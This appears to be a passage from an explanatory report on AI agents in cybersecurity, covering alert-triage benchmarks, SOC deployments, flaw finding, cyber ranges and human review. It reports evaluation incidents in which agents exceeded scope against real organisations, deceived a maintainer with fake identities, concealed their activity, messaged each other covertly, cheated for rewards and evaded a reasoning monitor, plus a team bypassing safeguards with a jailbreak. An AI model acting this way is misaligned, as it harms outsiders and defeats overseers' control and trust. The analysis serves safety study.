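*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, March 2026) introduced another benchmark, SIABench. It includes 135 alerts, each with a recording of the network traffic that triggered it. The agent had to decide whether each alert was real. The table shows the share of correct verdicts on each of the benchmark's two collections.

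| Model | 100 alerts, 50 real | 35 alerts, 5 real |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98% | 97.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96% | 88.6% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 89% | 85.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 75% | 51.4% |

The strongest models did far better than GPT-4o-mini, so ALERT-BENCH's results with GPT-4.1 may well understate what current agents can do. But SIABench gives the agent the right evidence, so it doesn't test the step where ALERT-BENCH's agents often went wrong. GPT-5 raised no false alarms on the 80 harmless alerts, but 80 is too few to settle the base-rate problem. That result would still be compatible with a false-alarm rate of 3.7%, or about 370 false alarms in 9,990 harmless alerts.

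Full investigations were harder. SIABench also has 25 incidents with 229 questions, such as how the attacker got in and which files they took. Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly answered an average of 82% of the questions per incident but got everything right in only 8 incidents, often because one wrong answer led to later errors. Some tasks also triggered GPT-5's policy restrictions. The team completed them using a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around such restrictions), which a SOC could hardly rely on.

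Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2025), in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, tested how much searching logs helps an agent investigate an alert. They invented an alert containing only the words "Suspicious behaviour" and paired it with two half-hour sets of logs, one with an attack and one without. Their agent started with a summary of the logs, chose from a short list of prepared queries, searched the text logs for keywords, summarised what it found and gave a verdict. It could repeat the process once if it needed more evidence.

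Four small models each investigated each set of logs 100 times. With the summary alone, they never identified the attack. With the full procedure, they identified it in 81–100% of runs and called the harmless logs malicious in 2 of 400 runs.

GPT-5-mini identified the attack every time, but it also called the harmless logs "uncertain" every time, usually after asking for a second round. In a SOC, it would have passed every alert to an analyst. The 100 repetitions show how consistent the models were on a single case, but not how the procedure would handle other attacks.

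### Results from working SOCs

Banstola and colleagues timed themselves handling eight real tickets, each once by hand and once with their agent. The tickets took 105 minutes in total by hand and 68 with the agent. But the second attempt at a ticket was easier because the researcher already knew the case. First attempts alone averaged about 16 minutes by hand and 10 with the agent, though on different tickets. These figures give only a rough estimate of the time saved, because there were so few tickets and the agent's developers handled them.

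The team then let experienced analysts use a later version of the agent, which ran on a model inside the university's network and could only read data. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) compares the agent's draft with the analyst's final report for 108 tickets from April to July 2026.

| Part of the draft | Tickets where the analyst kept it |
|---|---|
| At least some of the text | 91% |
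| The recommendation | 69% |
| The verdict | 67% |

Most disagreements were mild. The agent marked 40 alerts as uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of those as benign. Fifteen of the 26 involved the same kind of network tunnel, which students often set up on their own computers. The analysts knew this from experience, but the agent could not have learned it from any of its tools.

The agent and the analyst disagreed outright on seven tickets, and each time the agent chose malicious and the analyst benign. The team considers only one of these a clear error by the agent. On another ticket, the agent invented a suspicious domain name that looked just like a real search result. The analyst discovered this only by asking where the name had come from.

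Analysts barely used the agent until it began attaching a screenshot of each look-up, which its text-only model could not have made up. Its share of the SOC's tickets rose from 1.4% in the first four weeks to 47.9% in the last four. The team also changed the layout of the reports during that time, so the screenshots may not explain the whole increase.

Banstola and colleagues report time savings of 30–50% for the agent's three heaviest users, but the comparison relies on the analysts' own estimates of how long they took without the agent. For one of the three, the measured times don't clearly show a saving. The 67% figure for verdicts measures agreement rather than accuracy, because analysts chose which tickets to give the agent and read its verdict before reaching their own.

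Elastic, which sells security software, reports a larger improvement in its own SOC. Its agents' verdicts matched the analysts' 60% of the time at first and 92% after the company gave the agents more context. The agents now receive the instructions for each detection rule, details about the employee involved, and the outcomes of the past 30 days' cases under the same rule. The university's agent lacked this kind of local knowledge. However, Elastic's agents treat analysts' past verdicts as the truth, so if an analyst wrongly dismissed an attack, the agents could dismiss similar attacks.

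Elastic's 92% also measures agreement, and agreeing is very easy because analysts in the SOC can accept the agents' verdict and close a case with one button. The company gives no figure for missed attacks.

Vendor surveys report what customers believe they have gained. In Kohgadai's survey, 72% of teams using AI said it had cut investigation time by at least a quarter. But 46% of those that had built their own tools had since scrapped or replaced them, a result that also favors the vendor because it sells ready-made tools. *Agentic SOC explained*, a page by another vendor, Vectra AI, acknowledges that nearly every performance figure in this market is claimed by a vendor, commissioned by one or uncited.

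None of these reports from working SOCs measures how many attacks the agent missed, and checking a sample of dismissed alerts would rarely reveal them. Suppose an agent misses 4 of the 10 attacks among 10,000 alerts. A team that rechecked 500 randomly chosen alerts that the agent had dismissed would have about an 81% chance of finding none of the missed attacks. A SOC would get a much better estimate by staging harmless imitation attacks and counting how many the agent escalates.

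## Searching for vulnerabilities and testing networks

Agents can run simulated attacks with the owner's permission and search a program for flaws before a real attacker finds them. They can often show that a flaw is real by exploiting it, which gives clearer evidence than an alert usually does. The main danger is that an agent will attack a system it does not have permission to test.

### Finding, proving and patching a flaw

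Suppose the shop's website lets customers download their invoices, and an agent has to find and fix any security flaws in it. The work has four stages.

| Stage | What the agent does | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Reads the code and suspects that the website never checks whose invoice it is sending | Another part of the program already makes that check |
| Prove | Logs in to a test copy as one invented customer and downloads another's invoice | The test copy lacks a protection that the live site has |
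| Patch | Adds a check that the invoice belongs to the customer | The check covers only one of the two pages that send invoices |
| Check the patch | Repeats the proof, which should now fail, and runs the other tests | The shop's accountant can no longer open any invoices, and no test covers that |

Proving a flaw before reporting it saves developers a lot of time. If one suspicion in 20 is real and a developer needs half an hour to dismiss a false one, 1,000 unproven reports contain 50 real flaws, and developers spend 475 hours dismissing the rest. An agent that reports only what it can prove saves most of that time, though it will also leave out some real flaws.

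If the proof no longer works after the patch, the agent knows only that it has closed one route to the flaw. A patch that blocked only the invoice used in the proof would also pass this check, which would be another example of test gaming.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a contest called the AI Cyber Challenge for systems that do all this without human help, and announced the results in August 2025. Seven teams' systems searched widely used open-source software in which the organisers had planted flaws. The systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and patched 11. Planting flaws let the organisers count how many the systems missed, which nobody can do with ordinary software.

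By 2026, large companies were using agents to find flaws in their own products. In April, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave a small group of US organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, early access to its model Claude Mythos Preview. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) describes how the model handles the first two stages with little human guidance. The model reads the code, forms hypotheses about where the code might fail, tests them, and returns a report with a working exploit (a demonstration that an attacker could use the flaw).

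Anthropic reported that its partners identified more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month, most of which they had not yet disclosed. Mosk counted public disclosures, a stricter measure because firms usually validate a flaw before they publish it. Firms in the project more than doubled their disclosures compared with Chinese technology firms, which had no access. The increase was about 36 disclosures per firm per month, or roughly 470 a month across 13 firms. The two counts don't cover exactly the same software, but they suggest that firms are finding flaws much faster than they validate and disclose them.

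Vendors fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. This is encouraging, but the figure may leave out flaws that vendors have not yet addressed, and Mosk could not observe whether users installed the patches.

The effect on attackers is less clear. The share of these firms' flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds, from 1.4%, but the number of exploited flaws didn't change. If a firm discloses twice as many flaws and attackers exploit the same number, the share halves. The result is therefore good evidence that publishing more flaws didn't help attackers, but weak evidence that it stopped any attacks.

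Independent researchers, who earn bounties for reporting flaws, shifted toward other firms' code. Those who had worked only on the participating firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many elsewhere. Other vendors may therefore have benefited from the model even though they couldn't use it.

### Why a network test needs planning

An agent that searches a program can usually read all of its code, but an agent that tests a network sees only a small part of the network at the start. Suppose the shop wants to know whether someone who got into one office computer could reach the customer database.

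| Where the agent is | What it can now see | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| An office computer | A printer, a file server and the staff website | Only the file server lets it in |
| The file server | The backup system and a developer's computer | The backup system refuses, and the developer's computer lets it in |
| The developer's computer | A test database and the customer database | The test database is a dead end, and the other is the goal |

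The agent could not have included the developer's computer in its first plan, because it didn't know the computer existed. But it can plan its search. It has to choose which option to try first, decide when to give up on one, and remember the others so that it can go back to them. The most promising option may lead nowhere, a problem that lookahead is meant to address. On a long test, compaction also has to preserve the notes about dead ends, or the agent will try them again.

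A long chain of steps also demands high reliability. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, which takes 32 steps to complete. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. Mosk reports that it completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. If every step were equally hard, finishing 30% of the time would take about a 96% chance of getting through each one:

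$$0.963^{32} \approx 0.30.$$

An agent that completes each step of a 32-step attack 99% of the time would finish the whole attack 72% of the time. A small improvement on single steps can therefore make a big difference to a whole attack. The results in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* fit this pattern. On single network-attack tasks, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 100% of the time and the older GPT-5.6 Sol 94%. At 94% per step, a model would finish the 32-step attack only 14% of the time.

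### The hardest range so far

AISI then built a much harder range, Zero Energy. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), the work took five months. The security firm SpecterOps helped build the range, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed its design. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy has no planted weak path for the model to find, and it follows many of the practices that security experts recommend.

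AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both newer OpenAI models succeeded in every run they completed.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, while an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. A model with a true success rate of around 78% could also succeed twelve times in a row, but even that rate would be a large improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every time.

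Constantin writes that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. For many hours, the models repeated the same cycle of hypothesis and test as in a bug fix, rather than only running standard tools in a fixed order.

Three test conditions made the task easier than a real attack. AISI had turned off the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) rightly concludes that the result doesn't show that anyone with the public version could break into a real company.

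The absence of defenders could matter a great deal because these runs were long. Suppose a security team has a 5% chance of noticing the intruder each hour. The chance of going unnoticed for $t$ hours is then $0.95^t$, which is 11% for GPT-6 Astra's median run, 45% for GPT-6.2 Astra's and 76% for the fastest run. The 5% is invented, but the example shows how speed helps an attacker even when the success rate stays the same. AISI noted in an earlier report that its ranges had no penalty for setting off alerts, so an agent lost nothing by trying actions that might trigger them.

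### Attacks on real targets during tests

A cyber range protects outsiders only if the agent stays inside it. In 2026, Anthropic, AISI and OpenAI each reported tests in which agents attacked real people or organisations. In all of these tests, the agents could reach the real internet because the testers had allowed it or the isolation had failed. The models were also running with reduced safeguards.

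#### Anthropic's four incidents

In July, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. It added a fourth incident in September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. (Alignment is how reliably a model acts as its developers and users intend.) The task was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the agent has to get into a fictional target and retrieve a secret piece of text, the flag. The instructions said that each model had no internet access, but didn't specify which systems were in scope.

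| Model | How it treated the evidence | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Kept calling its surroundings a simulation despite clear signs that they were real | Published a malicious package in a public software library. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one to enter a security company's database |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Recognised a real company but assumed it was in scope, because it shared a name with the fictional target | Downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records |
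| An internal research model | Tested whether the internet was real and wrongly decided that it was a complete copy | Broke into unrelated accounts, then stopped when it realised its mistake |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic has not yet studied this case as closely | Broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task |

Anthropic changed its explanation between the two reports. In July it treated the incidents mainly as operational failures, because the models had written that they were in a simulation. In September it said it should not have relied so heavily on the models' stated beliefs. It now attributes the incidents to recklessness and to reasoning biased towards whatever conclusion let the model continue.

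The experiments behind that change are fairly convincing for Mythos 5. Anthropic restarted the model from points in the original run and edited the evidence it saw. Stronger hints that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to mention possible harm, but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When Anthropic showed the individual tool results to fresh copies of Mythos 5 without the history of the task, the copies were much more likely to read them as signs of a real system.

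Opus 4.7, by contrast, attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Its main mistake was about whether it had permission, and clearer instructions might have prevented it. The research model is less reassuring than the table suggests, because it continued the attack in most of the reruns.

#### AISI's July test

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models had to complete a cyber range. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

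In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting harm, although it says some actions had a limited effect on the outside world.

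Mythos 5 called the people it targeted "personas" and treated them as part of the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) asked it whether a software project's maintainer was real and examined its reasons. In 90% of its answers, it cited the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, as if only an AI or a planted character would have one. It also argued that the project suited the theme of the exercise, but it had found the project by searching for that theme, so the match was not evidence. The team listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

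The team then replayed the incident with simulated tools. They took the compaction summary from just before the attack, removed wording that described real people as simulated, and inserted up to 16 statements that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, or that the agent was on the real internet. With about four of these statements, Mythos 5 usually said, if asked, that the attack would harm someone and was out of scope. Even with all 16, it continued the attack or prepared to in all 25 runs.

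When the summary also included an instruction not to attack, the agent continued in only 3 of 25 runs. The instruction was far more effective than the facts alone, which should have been enough to stop the agent. That failure rate is still far too high for an agent that can reach real systems.

This replay also shows that compaction can cause problems other than lost instructions. The original summary presented the model's guess about "personas" as a fact to use in the next stretch of work.

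AISI attributes the behaviour mainly to the agent's persistence on a hard task, and partly to how AISI set up the test. In some runs, a faulty prompt wrongly led the agent to think it could succeed only by going beyond the intended task. AISI had also left internet access open without suitable monitoring, and had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. But some agents went out of scope even when they had the instructions needed to solve the task properly.

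Järviniemi and colleagues gave eight models 100 simulated security challenges to find out how common the behaviour is. Each challenge included a stated target and a history of failed attempts.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason given for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
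| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver an attack, mostly because it expected the attack to fail. A more capable model with the same attitude might therefore try.

The low rates for the newer Claude models are hard to interpret because those models were much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment, and they may have behaved better for that reason. GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, might have been more careful with a real target, since it correctly stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated. The rates also depend on the scenario. In Anthropic's own replication, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions roughly 30% of the time,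 and Mythos 5 about 80%. None of these percentages is a usable estimate of how often a model would attack outsiders in ordinary use.

#### OpenAI and Hugging Face

The largest of the incidents involved many agents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an evaluation called ExploitGym, in which each agent had to exploit a piece of software to retrieve a flag. An internal research model did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. The agents were supposed to work separately but found a way to leave each other messages. Some agents that got stuck searched outside companies for the answers, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

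These agents had little doubt that their targets were real. One noted that its attack on a third party was "arguably unauthorized" and could be risky, but continued because of the goal. Another stopped over the same concern, then went ahead after a fellow agent posted "GO", which it treated as authorisation. Other agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

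The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. They also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI says customer data was unaffected.

Most of this effort could not have raised the agents' scores. Many had already obtained the correct flag by cheating. They kept looking for the proper solution because they had read online that the evaluation also checked how an agent found the flag, which OpenAI's version did not do.

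OpenAI blames the incident on four habits: cheating to get a reward, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and a readiness to adopt other agents' goals. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by an OpenAI model before the incident. Those tasks made up 22% of the set but 93% of the ones that agents discussed in their messages.

OpenAI also found that training likely contributed to the incident. During one training run that helped to produce the research model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files, inspected system settings and tested the limits of their tools. They sometimes earned rewards after using unintended methods. One agent had to recreate a software package, but it exploited a flaw to copy the original and received a high reward. OpenAI says that reinforcing such methods "may have contributed" to the incident. The evidence doesn't support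 a stronger claim, because OpenAI did not train a second model without those rewards for comparison.

### Mistaken belief, persistence or a faulty test

Of the possible explanations, a mistaken belief that the target was simulated explains the least. It best fits Anthropic's internal research model, which stopped when it recognised that the target was real. But Opus 4.7 had identified its target as a real company, and many of OpenAI's agents had identified Hugging Face as an outside party. In AISI's replay, Mythos 5 continued even when it could recognise, if asked, that the attack would harm a real person.

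The replay has its own weakness, because the tools were simulated and a model might have noticed. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 rarely said its tool results were fake, and Anthropic's experiments on a separate incident are consistent with this finding. However, a model's answer to a question is different evidence from its behaviour during a task, and neither shows for certain what the model "believed".

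Three flaws in the tests made an attack on outsiders more likely: unsolvable tasks, access to real systems and missing rules about scope. Fixing any of them might have prevented some of the incidents. OpenAI later found that the instructions and harness it uses for ChatGPT could cut the rate at which a model attacked its infrastructure more than a hundredfold. But Opus 5.5 did not attack in the replay that Mythos 5 failed, so the test alone can't explain what Mythos 5 did.

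The best explanation for the most serious cases is that the agents kept pursuing the task despite contrary evidence. This explains why Mythos 5's bad arguments all led to the same conclusion, and why OpenAI's agents continued after raising objections themselves. It also fits Järviniemi and colleagues' finding that Mythos 5 became more likely to call the maintainer simulated as the task went on, although the evidence didn't support this.

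The origin of the habit is less clear. OpenAI saw unintended methods become more common during training. Anthropic also found biased reasoning in its training records, but it did not become more frequent over time, and the company could not identify a single cause. The two results are compatible because OpenAI counted what agents did, while Anthropic counted how they justified it. Anthropic also found that more alignment training reduced biased reasoning.

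The difference between the cases also affects how easily monitors can catch them. OpenAI's agents often wrote that they were doing something unauthorised, and the company found that its current monitors, which read a model's reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Anthropic's equivalent monitor, which reviews finished runs, missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that the target was simulated. Anthropic's newer live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught this kind of behaviour in tests.

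## Dividing decisions between the agent and people

A monitor can block an action that is plainly out of scope, but some actions are in scope and still hard to judge, such as disconnecting a server that may be compromised. A company that uses an agent has to decide whether the agent or a person makes that choice.

### Four arrangements

Suppose the shop's security team has confirmed that an attacker controls an office computer. The logs show that this computer connected to the server that takes customers' orders, but not whether the attacker got into the server. Isolating the server (cutting it off from the network) would stop an attack on it but also stop the shop from taking orders.

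| Arrangement | What the agent does | What a person does | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise | Lists the connection, the accounts involved and what the logs don't show | Weighs the evidence and decides | The summary leaves out a suspicious login |
| Recommend | Advises isolating the server and gives its reasons | Decides, then isolates the server | The person follows bad advice without checking it |
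| Act after approval | Prepares the isolation and waits | Approves or refuses | Nobody answers for an hour, or someone approves out of habit |
| Act and report | Isolates the server, then tells the team what it did and how to undo it | Reviews the action and reverses it if necessary | The shop loses orders over a false alarm |

An agent that only summarises or recommends can work with read-only access. An agent that acts after approval already has the access it needs to isolate a server, so the approval step has to be reliable.

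A company can divide decisions between the agent and people differently for different actions. SecurityInfoWatch's *Blackpoint Cyber Launches AI SOC Agent for Autonomous Identity Threat Response* (2026) reports that Blackpoint's agent contains "high-confidence" threats to Microsoft 365 and Google accounts by itself. This is the vendor's description, and it doesn't show how often the agent is right. Accounts are still a sensible place to start because a company can usually unlock one within minutes if the agent makes a mistake.

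### When to isolate the server

Let $p$ be the chance that the server is compromised, $L$ the loss that isolation would prevent if it is, and $C$ the cost of isolating it. Isolation is worthwhile when

$$pL > C, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{C}{L}.$$

If isolating the server costs 20,000 and would prevent a loss of 200,000, the threshold is 10%. At $p = 30\%$, isolation prevents a loss of 60,000 on average, three times its cost. At 5%, it prevents only 10,000 on average, so the agent should leave the server running and keep investigating.

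The threshold depends heavily on the circumstances.

| Situation | Act if $p$ is above |
|---|---|
| The basic case | 10% |
| Half the loss has already happened by the time someone decides | 20% |
| The team can quickly reconnect a clean server, so a false alarm costs only 5,000 | 2.7% |
| The agent would wipe the server, which also destroys records worth 150,000 | 85% |

The last two rows show why it matters whether an action is reversible. An agent that is 30% sure should isolate the server but not wipe it.

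Waiting for approval gives a person the chance to prevent an unnecessary isolation, but it also gives the attacker more time. Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2025), in *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination*, point out that a few minutes can be enough for ransomware to encrypt systems or spread. Let $d$ be the share of the loss that happens during the wait and $r$ the share of unnecessary isolations that the reviewer stops. If the reviewer never refuses a necessary isolation, asking first is better when

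$$r(1-p)C > p\,d\,L.$$

At $p = 30\%$, it is worth waiting for a perfect reviewer if less than about 23% of the loss happens during the wait. A ten-minute wait during the day might be short enough, but a wait until morning probably wouldn't be.

This assumes that $p$ is well calibrated, meaning that about 30% of the servers the agent rates at 30% really are compromised. If the true figure is 5%, each isolation loses the shop 10,000 on average. Agents can be overconfident, as when AIDA's Strategist was 95% confident about an email login that turned out to be harmless. Calibration errors matter most near an action's threshold. An agent that estimates 90% when the true figure is 60% still makes the right choice about isolation, but it would wrongly wipe the server.

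### Planning a response one observation at a time

The agent can also improve its estimate before acting. Suppose it starts at 5% and searches the order server's logs for an administrator login from the office computer. It would expect to find one on 80% of compromised servers and 10% of clean ones. If it finds one, the chance of compromise rises to

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.8}{0.05 \times 0.8 + 0.95 \times 0.1} \approx 30\%,$$

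and the agent should isolate the server. If it finds none, the chance falls to about 1%. The agent then faces a new choice with new information, and this repeats until the incident is over.

Gao, Hammar and Li (2026) treat the whole response this way in *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response*. They track six goals, each either met or not, and use a server infected with ransomware as their example.

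| Goal | Action |
|---|---|
| Contain the attack | Unplug the server and block traffic to the attacker's control server |
| Assess its extent | Check whether other machines have contacted the control server |
| Preserve evidence | Copy the entire disk before changing anything |
| Evict the attacker | Wipe the disk |
| Harden the system | Replace Windows XP with a supported version |
| Restore service | Recover the data from a trusted backup, reconnect the server and watch it |

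The order matters, because wiping the disk before copying it would destroy the evidence.

The agent can't observe directly which goals it has met, so it estimates this from logs and alerts. It also guesses the attacker's tactics. It then proposes three actions and simulates three complete recoveries from each. If $T_i(a)$ is the total recovery time in simulation $i$ after action $a$, the agent picks the action with the lowest average,

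$$\hat{Q}(a) = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{i=1}^{3} T_i(a).$$

It also predicts the alerts that should follow. If the real alerts are very different, GPT-5.2 suggests another explanation of the attack and the agent plans again, as in the replanning on surprises described earlier.

Gao and colleagues report that recovery was up to 23% faster with their 14-billion-parameter model than with larger general-purpose models from 2025. They counted each action as one unit of time, added a unit if GPT-5.2 judged the action unnecessary, and counted a failed recovery as 20 units. The result therefore shows that the plans were more efficient in GPT-5.2's judgement, not that recovery took fewer minutes. Writing a five-action plan took about 20 minutes, which is far too long for the first step against ransomware. Revising the guess about the attacker helped only a little, possibly because the test incidents were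 so short.

An earlier method by Hammar and colleagues also simulated the outcomes of several candidate actions and looked up current information about the vulnerabilities named in the logs. They report recovery times up to 22% shorter than with general-purpose models. Their system recommends actions to security staff, who make the decision.

*STAIR* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent carry out its plans on simulated networks. The agent keeps a graph of the affected machines, the attacker's steps, its own actions and their results. After each action it reassesses which goal to work on and can return to an earlier one. On 14 test incidents it scored 0.95 out of 1 for recovering the systems, stopping the attacker, running its actions successfully and keeping services available. Claude Code scored 0.86 with the same model, DeepSeek V4 Pro.

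One incident shows how the graph can help. Claude Code deleted a file that the attacker had created through an upload route, but left the route open. When the researchers repeated the attack, the file came back. STAIR's graph still listed the route as unresolved after the file was deleted, so the agent went on to deal with it.

Unlike Claude Code, STAIR also had a database of actions that had worked or failed in 30 practice incidents. Twelve of the 14 test incidents involved the same families of attack as the practice incidents, so some of the gain may come from practice. One lesson in the database was that shutting down a website stops an attack on it but also cuts off its users. In a similar case, the agent blocked only the malicious database queries and kept the site running. A less disruptive action like this can be worth taking at a much lower $p$ than full isolation.

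### Diagnosing outages

Agents also investigate accidental outages. A large online service may consist of hundreds of small programs that call one another, and the program that reports errors is often not the one that failed.

*Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways to find the cause of such failures, using 90 cases from eight public datasets. The table shows how often each method's first answer was right, averaged over the mid-tier models it was run on.

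| Method | How it investigates | First answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | The model writes and runs its own analysis | 77.2% |
| SQL agent | The model writes its own database queries | 72.8% |
| One-shot | The model reads a prepared package of evidence and answers once | 65.3% |
| FoA, the best of five published diagnosis agents | The program selects a standard procedure for the model to follow | 53.3% |
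| NSigma, the best method without a language model | A formula looks for unusually high measurements | 38.9% |

In one case, a shopping-cart program could no longer reach the inventory program. The cart reported many errors, while the inventory program reported none and stopped receiving requests. The procedure FoA chose didn't include reading the logs, so FoA identified the cart as the cause. The SQL agent searched the logs, found that the inventory program had refused the cart's connections, and confirmed that requests to it had fallen from about 1,450 a minute to zero. Bi and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that fixed procedures cause the lower accuracy in general. Showing this would require removing the procedures from one agent and testing it again.

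Stronger models were more accurate and more consistent. Codex got about 87% right in each of three attempts at the full set with GPT-6.1 Sol, but its score ranged from 62% to 76% with the weaker GPT-6 Luna. The best single result was 88.9%, at about 26 cents and under five minutes per case. That is cheap and fast enough to run on every outage, but about one first answer in nine was still wrong, so an agent that restarted whatever program it identified as the cause would sometimes interrupt a healthy one.

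An agent can also name the right cause of a failure without collecting the evidence needed to confirm it. *Cloud-OpsBench* (Lyu, 2026) tested agents on 754 simulated cloud failures, and GPT-5 did this in roughly 30% of cases. Someone who has to approve a repair can't tell such an answer from a lucky guess without investigating further.

### What advice does to analysts

The case for keeping a person in charge depends on that person noticing when the agent is wrong. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) tested this at Microsoft, which sells the agent. The study randomly divided 167 professional security analysts into three groups, and each analyst judged 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as possible phishing (attempts to trick people into revealing passwords or opening harmful files). One group had no help. Another saw the agent's verdicts and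 reasons, with the emails it considered malicious at the top. The third saw the emails in the same order but didn't know that an agent had chosen it.

The agent had judged all the original emails correctly, so Bono changed some of its verdicts to create mistakes. The table compares the group that saw the verdicts with the group that had no help.

| Type of email | With the agent's verdict | Without help |
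|---|---|---|
| Malicious, and the agent said so | 88% correct | 82% correct |
| Harmless, and the agent said so | 86% correct | 65% correct |
| Harmless, but the agent called it malicious | 54% wrong | 48% wrong |
| Malicious, but the agent called it harmless | 46% wrong | 17% wrong |

The advice helped analysts recognise harmless emails, but it also made them miss far more of the attacks that the agent had wrongly cleared. The differences in the first and third rows are not statistically significant, so there is no clear sign that analysts accepted the agent's warnings without checking them.

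*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier research on this problem, known as automation bias, and distinguishes acting on wrong advice from missing problems that the tool did not flag. Bono found clear evidence only of missed problems. The analysts' trust was partly reasonable because, according to their instructions, 95% of the agent's "not malicious" verdicts were correct.

Seeing the agent's verdicts did not make analysts significantly faster when they still read every email. Bono calculates that if analysts skipped the emails the agent had cleared, they would find 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute, or about three times as many under less favourable assumptions, including an agent that catches only 80% of attacks. In both cases, about 83% of the gain comes from having fewer emails to read.

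Bono recommends skipping the cleared emails, partly because analysts mostly agree with the agent about them. This is efficient, but analysts would then catch none of the attacks that the agent wrongly clears. Of every 100 such attacks, they would catch about 54 if they reviewed the emails with the agent's verdict and about 83 if they reviewed them without it. One compromise is to have analysts judge a sample of cleared emails without showing them the verdict. *Trusting the Tool* summarises research showing that asking people to decide before they see a recommendation reduces over-reliance.

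The university analysts studied by Banstola and colleagues overruled some of their agent's recommendations, mostly when the agent could not confidently classify the alert as malicious or benign. But they never added an action or chose a stronger one than the agent had suggested. The agent may have recommended enough each time, or the analysts may have checked more carefully for unnecessary actions than for missing ones. An independent review of the same tickets would be needed to tell which.

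Trust also tends to grow with use. *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) describes analysts who at first checked everything an AI assistant suggested and later stepped in only when they thought it necessary.

### How programmers supervise Claude Code

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found a similar change among programmers. The company analysed millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. Some came from Claude Code, where it could follow whole sessions, and the rest came from other companies' agents, where it could examine only one tool call at a time.

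Most uninterrupted stretches of work in Claude Code were short, with a median of about 45 seconds, but the longest grew quickly. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September to over 45 minutes in early January, then fell somewhat. The rise continued smoothly between model releases, so Anthropic argues that better models can't be the only reason. METR's time horizons measure how long a task would take a person, so they aren't comparable with these times.

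| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which Claude Code could act without any approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
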